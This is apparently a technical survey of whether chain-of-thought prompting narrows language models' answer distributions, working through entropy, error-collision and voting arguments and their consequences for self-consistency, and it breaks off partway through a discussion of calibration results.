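# Whether chain-of-thought prompting narrows a language model's answers, and what that means for methods that sample many answers

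## Chain-of-thought prompting, repeated sampling and the claim to be tested

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out its working before it answers. Large models solve multi-step problems more accurately this way. When a model is asked the same question many times, its final answers also seem to match one another more often if it has written out the steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, observed this in three models. They inferred that reasoning narrows the range of answers and left the explanation to later work.

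The inference matters because of a popular method, self-consistency, which samples many answers to one question and returns the most common. The method needs the answers to vary, since forty identical answers are no more useful than one. Its users also treat high agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Both are a concern if writing out the steps leads more samples to the same answer whether or not it is right, rather than leading more of them to the right answer.

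### How a model samples an answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08.

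Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same question always produces the same text. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so "The" comes up about one time in three. The probabilities of all later tokens depend on that draw.

Temperature is a setting that makes the draws more or less adventurous. The program divides every score by the temperature τ before it applies the softmax, so that a token with score $u_i$ gets the probability

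$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. Close to 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. High temperatures flatten the distribution, and at 10 all four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

Temperature, though, controls the randomness of each token rather than of the answer as a whole. A model that answers directly samples only the few tokens of the answer. A model that reasons first also samples every token of the reasoning, and an unusual token early on can change the rest of the calculation. So when an experiment compares answers with and without reasoning, using the same temperature for both does not guarantee the same amount of randomness in the final answers.

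### Prompting a model to reason, and training it to

Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. For most of their arithmetic tests, they put the same eight worked examples before each question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the worked examples contained only answers. When they included the steps, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

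On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the prompts more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved, while smaller ones wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. That size limit no longer holds. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Li and colleagues used, has about seven billion parameters and solves more of GSM8K than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did in 2022.

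Wei and colleagues also tried to rule out two other explanations of the gain. They had the model print a row of dots as long as the equation the problem required, to test whether extra tokens help only by giving the model more computation. Accuracy stayed about where it was with direct answering. They also had the model write the chain after the answer, to test whether the chain only calls up relevant knowledge, and again accuracy hardly moved. So the steps have to carry content and come before the answer. These experiments don't show how much answers vary, because they used greedy decoding, which yields a single answer per question.

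A prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, the numbers set during training. A reasoning model's developers have trained it to write long chains without being asked, which has changed its weights. With a prompted model, one can compare answers with and without a chain and know that the same weights produced both. Switching off the chain in a reasoning model doesn't undo the training's effect on its answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports an experiment that did this, and on most tasks the final answers stayed about as uniform without the chain as with it. Li and colleagues' claim is about prompts, so results from reasoning models are only indirect evidence about it.

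### Voting over many chains

Self-consistency came two months after chain-of-thought prompting, from an overlapping group at Google. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a procedure of three steps:

1. Prompt the model with worked examples that include chains.
2. Sample several chains independently, instead of decoding one greedily. Wang and colleagues drew 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
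3. Set the chains aside, count the final answers and return the most common one.

If $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the final answers of $m$ chains, the procedure returns the answer $a$ that maximises $\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, where the indicator is 1 if $a_i = a$ and 0 otherwise. The formula uses only each chain's final answer. As $m$ grows, the vote shares approach the model's answer distribution, which is the probability of each final answer over all the chains the model might write.

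One of their examples shows how the vote can correct a mistake. Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he rode between the stops. PaLM's greedy chain subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40. One sampled chain computes 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another places the second stop at mile 45, subtracts 20, and also reaches 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while faulty chains tend to reach different answers. On GSM8K, the vote raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model gave its text produced 74.1% accuracy, about the same as a plain count.

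The gain from voting depends on variety among the sampled answers. Li and colleagues report Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at several temperatures and numbers of samples. At temperature 0 the model scores 79% with either one sample or forty, because all forty are identical. At temperature 1 a single answer is right 61% of the time, but a vote of forty is right 89% of the time. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that voting was less accurate when they generated the chains by beam search, which produces less varied text, than when they used sampling.

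They also found that the share of chains behind the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating a low share as a warning. This made agreement a measure of confidence as well as a way to choose an answer. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* calls the method "notoriously expensive", and *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes variants that sample fewer chains by stopping as soon as the votes so far agree. If a prompt raised agreement without raising accuracy, these variants would stop sooner on wrong answers too.

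### Four measures of spread

Whether answers have "narrowed" depends partly on how one measures it. For example, a model sampled ten times on one problem might answer 18 five times, 26 three times, and 12 and 20 once each.

Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, here 5/10 = 0.5. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, pointed out that agreement alone can mislead because it ignores how common the second answer is. A tie of five against five also has an agreement of 0.5, even though neither answer is ahead. They therefore proposed the first-second distance, which is the share of the most common answer minus the share of the second most common. It is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the ten answers above and 0 for the tie.

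Answer entropy uses the whole distribution. If answer $i$ has the share $p_i$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. For the ten answers, this is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.33 + 0.33, or about 1.69 bits. It would be 0 if all ten were the same and 3.32 if all ten differed. The crudest measure is the number of distinct answers, here 4. That number tends to grow with more samples, so it means little unless the sample sizes match.

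These measures can pull apart. Suppose a different prompt yields 18 six times and four other answers once each:

| | First set (5, 3, 1, 1) | Second set (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| First-second distance | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Answer entropy | 1.69 bits | 1.77 bits |
| Distinct answers | 4 | 5 |

The first-second distance has more than doubled, and yet the answers cover a slightly wider range, by entropy and by simple count. The leader pulled ahead mainly because its strongest rival broke up. (Readers who compare papers should also check which entropy they are looking at. Lyu and colleagues divide it by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers and subtract the result from 1, so that higher means more consistent. On their scale the first set scores 0.16 and the second 0.24, which reverses the verdict of plain entropy.)

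### Li and colleagues' observation

Li and colleagues posted their paper in February 2025, and it appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics that summer. The paper is mainly about a method for adjusting the temperature while sampling. It compares prompts in one chart and one short paragraph, using the first-second distance as the measure. With chain-of-thought prompting, the distance rose from 0.17 to 0.30 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.15 to 0.19 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and from 0.16 to 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning "narrows the output space and reduces diversity, thereby increasing answer confidence". They add that investigating the phenomenon is not the focus of the paper.

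"Confidence" here means the gap between the top two answers across many chains. This can behave quite differently from the probability a model gives its answer at the end of a single chain.

The change was in the same direction for all three models, which is some evidence that the effect is real. But its size ranges from 0.04 to 0.39, and the largest change was in the only base model, which was not tuned to follow instructions. Li and colleagues do not state which questions they used for the chart, at what temperature they sampled, or how many samples they drew. Their main experiments use GSM8K and MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, so the questions were probably mathematical.

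Using few samples can inflate the measured distance. Suppose a model's true answer distribution is an exact tie between two answers, so that the true distance is 0. Ten samples will usually not split five and five, and the distance computed from them averages about 0.25, which is more than any of the three models showed without the prompt. With a hundred samples, the average would be about 0.08. Some of each reported value may therefore be sampling noise, and the amount of noise may differ between the two prompts.

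Even with those details, the chart could not establish the cause. The distance measures the top answer's lead, which can grow without the range of answers shrinking, as the invented sets show. Entropies or counts of distinct answers for the same comparison would have tested directly whether the range narrowed.

The bigger gap is that higher accuracy alone could increase the distance, because if writing out the steps lets a model solve problems it would otherwise have guessed at, the right answer takes a larger share of the votes. An appendix to the same paper lists distances and accuracies for four models, and the models fall in the same order on both, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct (a distance of 0.349, and 66.6% accuracy when voting over ten answers) to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.656 and 90.8%). Li and colleagues remark there that stronger models tend to give more confident predictions. The comparison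 is between models rather than prompts, but a prompt that makes a model stronger could well have the same effect.

The claim about narrowing combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether narrowing happens, which requires several measures of spread on the same test questions under both prompts, with enough samples. The second is where the narrowing comes from. If eight of ten answers are 18 and two are 26, the distance is 0.6, and it is the same if eight are 26 and two are 18. If 18 is correct, the first pattern could come from better reasoning, while in the second most samples have converged on a wrong answer. Distinguishing the two requires both checking the answers against the correct ones and looking at how the wrong answers are distributed.

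The remaining question is whether narrowing harms methods that rely on varied answers, and answering the other two does not settle it. Narrowing does not hurt a majority vote when the samples concentrate on the right answer. The vote can also still be correct when the wrong answers become much less varied, as long as no single wrong answer becomes more common than the right one. If one does, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

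## Theory: when reasoning must narrow the answers and when it need not

Probability theory guarantees that a model's final answer is, on average, at least as easy to predict after reading its chain of thought as before. It doesn't guarantee that different chains reach the same answer, or that answers given after reasoning vary less than answers given directly.

### Adding up over the chains a model might write

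Take one question together with its prompt, and call them $x$. A model that reasons first samples a chain $r$, with probability $p(r \mid x)$, and then an answer $a$, with probability $p(a \mid x, r)$. Multiplying the two gives the probability of getting that chain and that answer, as *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) sets out. The answer distribution is the total over all chains:

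$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Within-chain confidence is the last factor, the probability of an answer given the one chain the model wrote. Agreement between sampled answers depends on the whole sum over chains. If half of all chains lead to 18 and half to 26, each with near certainty, the model will look confident in any single chain, but forty sampled chains will split roughly evenly between the two answers.

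Entropy puts numbers on the difference. Let $A$ stand for the answer and $R$ for the chain, both random. $H(A)$ is then the answer entropy from the previous section. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid R)$ is the entropy that remains once the chain is known, averaged over chains. The mutual information $I(A;R)$ measures how much the chain reveals about the answer, and its definition is $H(A) + H(R) - H(A,R)$. The entropy of the pair, $H(A,R)$, equals the entropy of the chain plus whatever uncertainty about the answer remains afterwards, which is $H(R) + H(A \mid R)$. Substituting this into the definition cancels $H(R)$ and leaves

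$$H(A) = H(A \mid R) + I(A;R)$$

The spread of the answers is therefore the average uncertainty left after a chain plus the disagreement between chains. Mutual information is never negative, so $H(A \mid R)$ can't exceed $H(A)$, which is the guarantee mentioned at the start. It holds on average, but an individual chain can still leave the answer more uncertain than it was before.

In practice, the uncertainty about the answer at the end of a chain is often small. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models, which take images as well as text, reasoned and answered over several rounds with their earlier chains and answers still in the input. After a single round, the log-probability of the answer moved close to zero, or near certainty. The paper argues that one chain building towards a conclusion has a weaker version of the same effect. But if $H(A \mid R)$ is zero, the identity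 reduces to $H(A) = I(A;R)$. All the variation in answers is then between chains, and it can be as large as the number of possible answers allows.

Both sides of the inequality measure the entropy of answers that the model gives after reasoning, one with the chain known and the other with it unknown. Direct answering is a separate process, and its entropy appears on neither side. So although a chain supplies information, and information reduces entropy, it does not follow that answers after reasoning vary less than direct answers.

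The same mistake can occur when measuring entropy. *Measuring Reasoning Utility* tracks the entropy of the answer from before the first reasoning step to after the last. Theory guarantees that this entropy falls on average when the answers come at the end of complete chains. If an experimenter instead gets the starting value by making the model answer immediately, the guarantee doesn't cover the first drop, because that drop compares two different processes.

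The identity also applies to one question at a time. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) notes that for random prompts, a bound on the entropy of the pooled answers needs an extra term for the information the prompt carries about the answer. For example, if a model has a different answer for each of 64 questions and gives that answer every time, its answer entropy is zero on every question, but its pooled answers have an entropy of 6 bits.

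### Why direct answers can follow a different distribution

For an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation, the sum over chains would equal the direct answer distribution, because both would express the same beliefs about the same question. In a language model the two need not match, because the network computes the direct probabilities from a text without a chain and the terms of the sum from many texts that each contain one. Training may or may not make them match.

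Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, proved that direct answers and answers reached through intermediate steps must have different distributions in one simple setting. They considered a row of variables in which each depends on the one before. A model learns only from neighbouring pairs, under a training objective that also pulls its predictions towards equal probabilities. When asked directly about two variables that never appeared together, the model spreads its probability evenly over all values. If it generates the variables in between and averages over many such runs, its estimate is a mixture of the true probability and the even spread, and so is closer to the truth. For example, if the true probability of "yes" is 0.9 and the mixture is half and half, direct prediction gives 0.5 and prediction through the steps gives 0.7. Reasoning narrows the answers here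 because the true distribution is narrower than an even spread.

With a small change, the same mechanism widens the range of answers. Prystawski and colleagues found that trained models tend to answer direct questions about unseen pairs with the overall frequency of each value, ignoring the evidence. Suppose "yes" is right 95% of the time overall but only 50% of the time given the evidence in this question. Direct prediction then gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, and an equal mixture of the two probabilities gives 0.725. The reasoned answers are more varied and better than the direct ones, so even reasoning that works doesn't always narrow the answers.

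The opposite assumption, that reasoning leaves beliefs unchanged on average, is called the martingale property in statistics. A rational reasoner can't predict which way its own belief will move, so the average of its later beliefs equals its present one. If a model had this property on every question, starting from the probabilities it gives when it answers directly, each chain could end near certainty, but the answers over many chains would be exactly as spread out as before. Narrowing across chains would therefore depart from the property. This needn't be a fault, since a model in Prystawski and colleagues' setting departs from it by making better use of what it has learned.

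He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models behave this way. They regressed the change in belief over a chain on the starting belief, which should give a slope of zero. In event forecasting, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers, they mostly found positive slopes, meaning that the higher the starting belief, the more it tended to rise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used the same score on an optimisation task and found no such entrenchment, as the first step seemed to overwrite most of the starting belief.

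Neither result measures how a model's distribution of answers differs between answering directly and reasoning first. In the study by He and colleagues, a second model judged the beliefs from the text at the beginning and end of the output. A slope across many questions can also be zero while individual questions shift in both directions. Still, the two papers make it hard to assume that reasoning moves beliefs in one standard way.

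### One level of confidence, three distributions

The model's confidence within each chain does not determine how often different chains reach each answer. Suppose the possible answers to a question are 18, 26 and 12, and only 18 is correct. When it answers directly, the model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. After any chain of reasoning, it gives 0.98 to that chain's conclusion and 0.01 to each of the other answers.

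The remaining assumption is how often chains reach each conclusion. "Helpful" chains conclude 18, 26 and 12 in the proportions 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. For "misleading" chains the proportions are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and for "divided" chains they are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. For example, with helpful chains the probability of answering 18 is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.786.

| | 18 (correct) | 26 | 12 | First-second distance | Answer entropy |
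|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 0.05 | 1.56 bits |
| Helpful chains | 0.786 | 0.156 | 0.059 | 0.63 | 0.93 bits |
| Misleading chains | 0.253 | 0.689 | 0.059 | 0.44 | 1.11 bits |
| Divided chains | 0.359 | 0.330 | 0.311 | 0.03 | 1.58 bits |

Helpful and misleading chains both narrow the answers, helpful ones toward the correct answer and misleading ones toward a wrong one. Divided chains leave the answers slightly more spread out than direct answering does, with entropy close to the maximum of 1.585 bits for three answers. In all three cases, 0.16 bits of entropy remain at the end of a chain. The rest comes from disagreement between chains, which is 0.77 bits for helpful chains, 0.95 for misleading chains and 1.42 for divided chains.

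A user who sees a single answer with a probability of 0.98 can't tell which case applies. Sampling many chains would reveal the divided case, but it wouldn't distinguish helpful chains from misleading ones, because both raise Li and colleagues' measure, the first-second distance, far above its value under direct answering.

### How much narrowing accuracy produces by itself

Two quantities separate the helpful chains from the misleading ones. From here on, let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the question, meaning the probability that one sample is right. Let $C$ be the error collision rate, the probability that two independently sampled wrong answers are identical. Two samples can match in two ways. Both are right with probability $a^2$, and they then match because there is only one correct answer. Both are wrong with probability $(1-a)^2$, and a share $C$ of those pairs match. So

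$$P(\text{two samples match}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2\,C$$

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gives a way to estimate $C$ from a set of samples and found it higher with reasoning switched on than off in all ten comparisons. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_w$ of them give the particular wrong answer $w$, the estimate is

$$C = \sum_w \frac{n_w(n_w-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

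In the previous section's first set of ten answers, five are wrong if 18 is right: 26 appears three times, and 12 and 20 appear once each. The estimate is then (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. Summing the squared shares of the wrong answers would give 0.44, which is too high because it pairs each sample with itself.

The next table gives the probability that two samples match, for several levels of accuracy and of $C$.

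| | Accuracy 0.2 | Accuracy 0.4 | Accuracy 0.6 | Accuracy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ = 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| $C$ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| $C$ = 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

With $C$ fixed at 0.2, an increase in accuracy from 0.4 to 0.8 nearly triples the chance of a match, though the wrong answers are as scattered as before. At an accuracy of 0.8, $C$ hardly matters, so a high match rate there reveals almost nothing about how the errors cluster. At low accuracy the relation can even reverse: with $C$ at 0.8, a model that improves from 0.2 to 0.4 agrees with itself less, because it now divides its samples between the truth and a favourite mistake. (The match probability is lowest where accuracy equals $C/(1+C)$.)

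In the three-answer example, direct answering has a $C$ of 0.51, and two samples match with probability 0.345. Helpful chains raise the match probability to 0.645. It would have reached 0.641 with $C$ unchanged at 0.51, so accuracy accounts for nearly all of the rise. Misleading chains raise the match probability to 0.542 and $C$ to 0.86. With $C$ unchanged, the match probability would have been only 0.351. A rise in agreement is therefore evidence of more concentrated errors only if $C$ has also risen enough to affect agreement at the new level of accuracy.

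$C$ can rise sharply even when reasoning hasn't drawn samples towards an error. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, misreads it in one particular way 20% of the time, and makes slips the other 30%, spread evenly over thirty different wrong answers. Its $C$ is 0.17. If reasoning turns every slip into a correct answer but the misreading stays at 20%, accuracy rises to 80% and $C$ rises to 1, because every remaining wrong answer is the same. So one needs to know how often the most common wrong answer occurs among all samples as well as among the wrong ones.

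The answer format sets a lower bound on the collision rate $C$. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so $C$ is always 1. A test with four options has three wrong answers, so $C$ can't be below one third. Open-ended questions have no such bound, so collision rates from different formats aren't directly comparable.

The formula holds for each question, but putting a benchmark's average accuracy into it gives the wrong result. Suppose a model always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, with $C$ at 0.2. Two of its samples match with probability 1 on the first half and 0.2 on the second, which averages 0.6. The formula with the average accuracy of 0.5 gives 0.3. An analyst who used it could mistake the difference between easy and hard questions for clustering among the errors.

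### What a vote does with the answer distribution

The effect on majority voting depends on which answer leads and by how much. Suppose there are $m$ possible answers, and the most common has a probability at least $g$ higher than any other. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, prove that a vote of $K$ independent samples returns this answer with probability at least

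$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-Kg^2/2}$$

The proof compares the leading answer with one rival at a time. Each sample scores +1 if it gives the leading answer, −1 if it gives the rival's, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the gap between the two answers' probabilities, which is at least $g$. The rival can tie or beat the leader only if the $K$ scores sum to zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded quantities falls far below its expected value, and here the bound is $e^{-Kg^2/2}$. Summing this bound over the $m-1$ rivals gives the theorem.

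The number of samples the theorem requires grows as $1/g^2$, so it is large when the lead is small. For a 95% guarantee, the theorem requires 19 samples with the helpful chains, 39 with the misleading ones, about 2,950 with direct answering and about 8,700 with the divided chains. These numbers are conservative, but voting does need many more samples when the lead is small. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) constructs a case with two close answers in which $1/g^2$ samples are too few for a reliable vote.

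Nothing in the theorem refers to the correct answer. When a wrong answer leads, the vote converges on it just as quickly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove the matching result for that case. If a wrong answer has probability $p_w$ and the right one a smaller probability $p_c$, the chance that the vote returns the right one is at most

$$e^{-K(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{p_c})^2}$$

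For the misleading chains and forty samples, this comes to 1.4%.

With only three possible answers, one can calculate the exact chance that 18 wins by adding its chances of winning across every possible split of the votes. In a vote of five, 18 wins if it gets at least three votes, and it has an even chance if it ties for first with two, because ties are settled at random. For the misleading chains, these two cases contribute 10.6 and 2.9 percentage points. The table shows how often the vote returns 18.

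| | One sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 40% | 44% | 61% |
| Helpful chains | 79% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| Misleading chains | 25% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Divided chains | 36% | 38% | 46% |

Voting makes the misleading chains much less accurate. A single sample is right a quarter of the time, but a vote over forty samples is almost never right, whereas a vote over forty direct answers would have been right 61% of the time. More varied answers don't necessarily make voting more accurate. The divided chains produce the most spread-out answers in the table, but voting over them is less accurate than voting over direct answers because 18 has a smaller lead.

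In *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, Li and Long (2026) call voting a "mode amplifier" for this reason (the mode is the most common answer). They report that wrong answers outvoted right ones on more than a quarter of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

This also limits what a statistical certificate for a vote can show. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan designed a rule that keeps sampling until the leading answer is reliably ahead of both its nearest rival and all the remaining answers combined. The method in *CITE* (2026) requires less, testing only whether a chosen answer is the single most common one. Applied to the misleading chains, either method could correctly certify 26 as the model's most common answer, even though 26 is wrong. Li and Long conclude that certifying accuracy requires questions with known answers.

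All of these results assume that the samples are independent given the prompt. This holds when the model generates each chain separately from the same prompt, but not when it has its earlier attempts in context.

### An account of why entropy falls

In *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training* (December 2024; later version at the International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025), Wu, Xu and colleagues propose a theory of how entropy changes during reasoning. They compare chain-of-thought reasoning with self-training, in which a classifier labels new data and then learns from its own labels. They argue that both processes reuse what the model has generated to reduce its uncertainty step by step, which turns some early mistakes into correct answers. They measure this uncertainty by semantic entropy, the entropy of the answers after those with the same meaning are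 grouped.

The theorem covers only self-training. It assumes that points in a plane come from two bell-shaped clouds, one for each class, and that the classifier starts with a small error rate. Each round of training rotates the classifier towards the best possible one. Depending on where a point lies, the entropy of its label may fall throughout training or rise throughout. In two narrow regions, it changes direction partway through.

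The directions in which entropy only rises span as wide an angle as those in which it only falls. Average entropy falls because the data are denser near the direction the classifier is turning towards. So even in the case with a proof, the average falls because the classifier began mostly right and is getting better.

Wu and colleagues extend the result to language models by analogy. An initial chain takes the place of the initial classifier, and chains that very probably lead to the correct answer take the place of the best classifier. They assume that a model becomes more likely to answer correctly as semantic entropy falls, where the original result has a proof that training rotates the classifier the right way. The misleading chains above violate this assumption, since entropy drops from 1.56 to 1.11 bits while accuracy drops from 40% to 25%. Such cases are consistent with the rules of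 probability, and only data can show how common they are.

They also argue more directly that a chain is a path through a tree of possible steps, and that the further a correct path extends, the fewer answers remain reachable from it. This is plausible, but it holds for incorrect paths too. It also describes what happens along one path, which is the $H(A \mid R)$ part of the identity. Two chains that diverge early can each leave only one reachable answer, and those answers can differ.

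Their own examples include exceptions. They ran GPT-3.5 for three rounds on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, giving it its earlier chains each time. Entropy fell on some questions but rose, stayed the same or changed direction on others.

Wu and colleagues include a problem about counting the ways to travel through five places, with 3, 4, 1 and 3 buses on successive legs. The correct answer is 36. The three sampled chains produced 36, 36 and 186,624 in the first round, then 186,624, 36 and 186,624 in the second. The entropy was 0.92 bits both times, but the majority answer changed from right to wrong. Wu and colleagues call this over-reasoning. When they repeated the rounds a fixed number of times, accuracy on AQuA peaked at 67.3% and fell to 62.6% by the fifth round.

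They still found low entropy useful in practice. They chose prompts that gave low entropy and stopped the reasoning once the samples mostly agreed. Otherwise, they asked the model for a new approach. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks was 83.7%, compared with 79.5% for an ordinary vote of three. This suggests that low entropy was a reasonable sign of correctness for that model on those tasks. It doesn't show that lowering entropy makes answers correct, because the method also used extra rounds of reasoning on the hard questions, which could also have raised accuracy. Their entropy measurements start from the first round of reasoning, so they don't compare reasoning with direct answering.

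Two experiments that Althoubi cites also count against a general law. Ghosal and colleagues forced reasoning models to keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped, and the answers became more varied and less accurate. Tan and colleagues found questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all fifteen samples.

A conditional version of the account holds. If the correct answer is already the most probable and further reasoning moves the same fraction of each wrong answer's probability to it, entropy must fall. But the proportions among the wrong answers stay the same, so $C$ does not change and the narrowing comes entirely from higher accuracy.

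## Probability of the answer after a single chain

Language models usually give their final answer a higher probability after writing a chain than when they answer directly. The rise occurs for both right and wrong answers, and better accuracy does not fully explain it. Researchers can read this probability from the softmax output where the answer appears, so they need only one chain per question to measure it.

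### Confidence as a way to find chains

The rise in confidence first proved useful for picking out good answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models questions without worked examples or instructions to reason. Greedy decoding mostly produced direct answers. Wang and Zhou instead started one continuation from each of the ten most probable first tokens and decoded greedily from there. Some of these continuations contained a chain of thought.

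To choose among the ten, they measured how strongly the model preferred each token of the final answer to the next most probable token. For an answer of $n$ tokens, where $p^1_t$ and $p^2_t$ are the two highest probabilities at token $t$, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(p^1_t - p^2_t\right)$$

The score resembles the first-second distance, but it compares tokens within one continuation.

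In one example, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. PaLM 2's greedy continuation gave $60, with a score of 0.029. Several others also gave $60, with scores of at most 0.058, so a majority vote would have returned that answer. The continuation from the tenth-ranked token calculated the discount and reached the correct answer, $64, with a score of 0.994.

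On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, the highest-scoring continuation contained a chain of thought 88% of the time. Choosing that continuation raised PaLM 2 Large's accuracy on those questions from 44% to 72%. Choosing the continuation whose full text was most probable gave 37%, so the useful signal was in the probability of the answer tokens.

All ten continuations followed the same prompt, so its wording can't explain the difference in confidence. But the continuations with chains were also right more often, and the score was less useful once every continuation had a chain. When Wang and Zhou told PaLM 2 Large to reason step by step, the highest-scoring of ten continuations was right on 78.6% of GSM8K, compared with 85.3% for an ordinary vote of ten. For Mistral-7B, the two methods were nearly equal, at 40.2% and 39.4%. High confidence after one chain was a good sign that PaLM 2 had reasoned,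 but a weaker guide than voting to whether it had reasoned correctly. Adding up the scores behind each answer, which combines confidence with voting, did best for both models. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) later extended the score to free-form answers, and *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses it to select a model's most confident answer.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, gave Llama and Gemma models four examples, with either worked steps or answers only, and decoded greedily. When the examples included steps, the models gave higher probabilities to the tokens of the closing phrase "answer is ...". Part of that increase may have little to do with the answer itself, because the probabilities of "answer" and "is" depend on how closely the model follows the format of the examples.

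Their entropy measurements avoid this problem. They used three tasks with a fixed set of answers: AQuA, which has five options, and two yes-or-no tasks. They took the probabilities of the options at the position of the answer, rescaled them to add up to one, and calculated the entropy. The entropy was substantially lower after a chain than with direct answering, and it was also lower for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

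But accuracy rose at the same time. In Coin Flip, one of the yes-or-no tasks, the model has to say whether a coin is still heads up after some people have flipped it and others have not. Llama 3.1 8B was right 46% of the time when it answered directly and 100% of the time with a chain. A model that is always right ought to be nearly certain, so a fall in entropy on this task is not a sign of overconfidence. Testing whether a chain makes a model overconfident requires comparing the change in confidence with the change in accuracy.

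### Confidence in wrong answers

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, made this comparison on MMLU, a test of more than 15,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. In one prompt, they asked the model to respond only with the letter of its answer. In the other, they asked it to think step by step, considering at least three steps, and then give the letter. Both prompts included the same worked example about a car's average speed, but only the second showed the calculation. They measured confidence as the probability of the letter the model chose.

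Average confidence rose in all seven models when they reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose too, which could explain part of the increase, since models tend to be more confident when they are right. But Fu and colleagues also examined right and wrong answers separately and found that confidence rose for both, with a larger increase for wrong answers.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. Right answers start with higher probabilities, so they have less room to rise. An average of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. The wrong answers before and after the chain also come from different sets of questions. Reasoning may correct many of the low-confidence wrong answers and leave the high-confidence ones. The average confidence of the remaining wrong answers would then rise even if the chain had no effect on them.

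The study's calibration results are more informative. Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

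Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model's average confidence in a bin is 0.9 and 70% of the answers in it are right, the gap is 0.2.

Fu and colleagues calculated this error for all questions and again for only the questions where a model chose the same option under both prompts.

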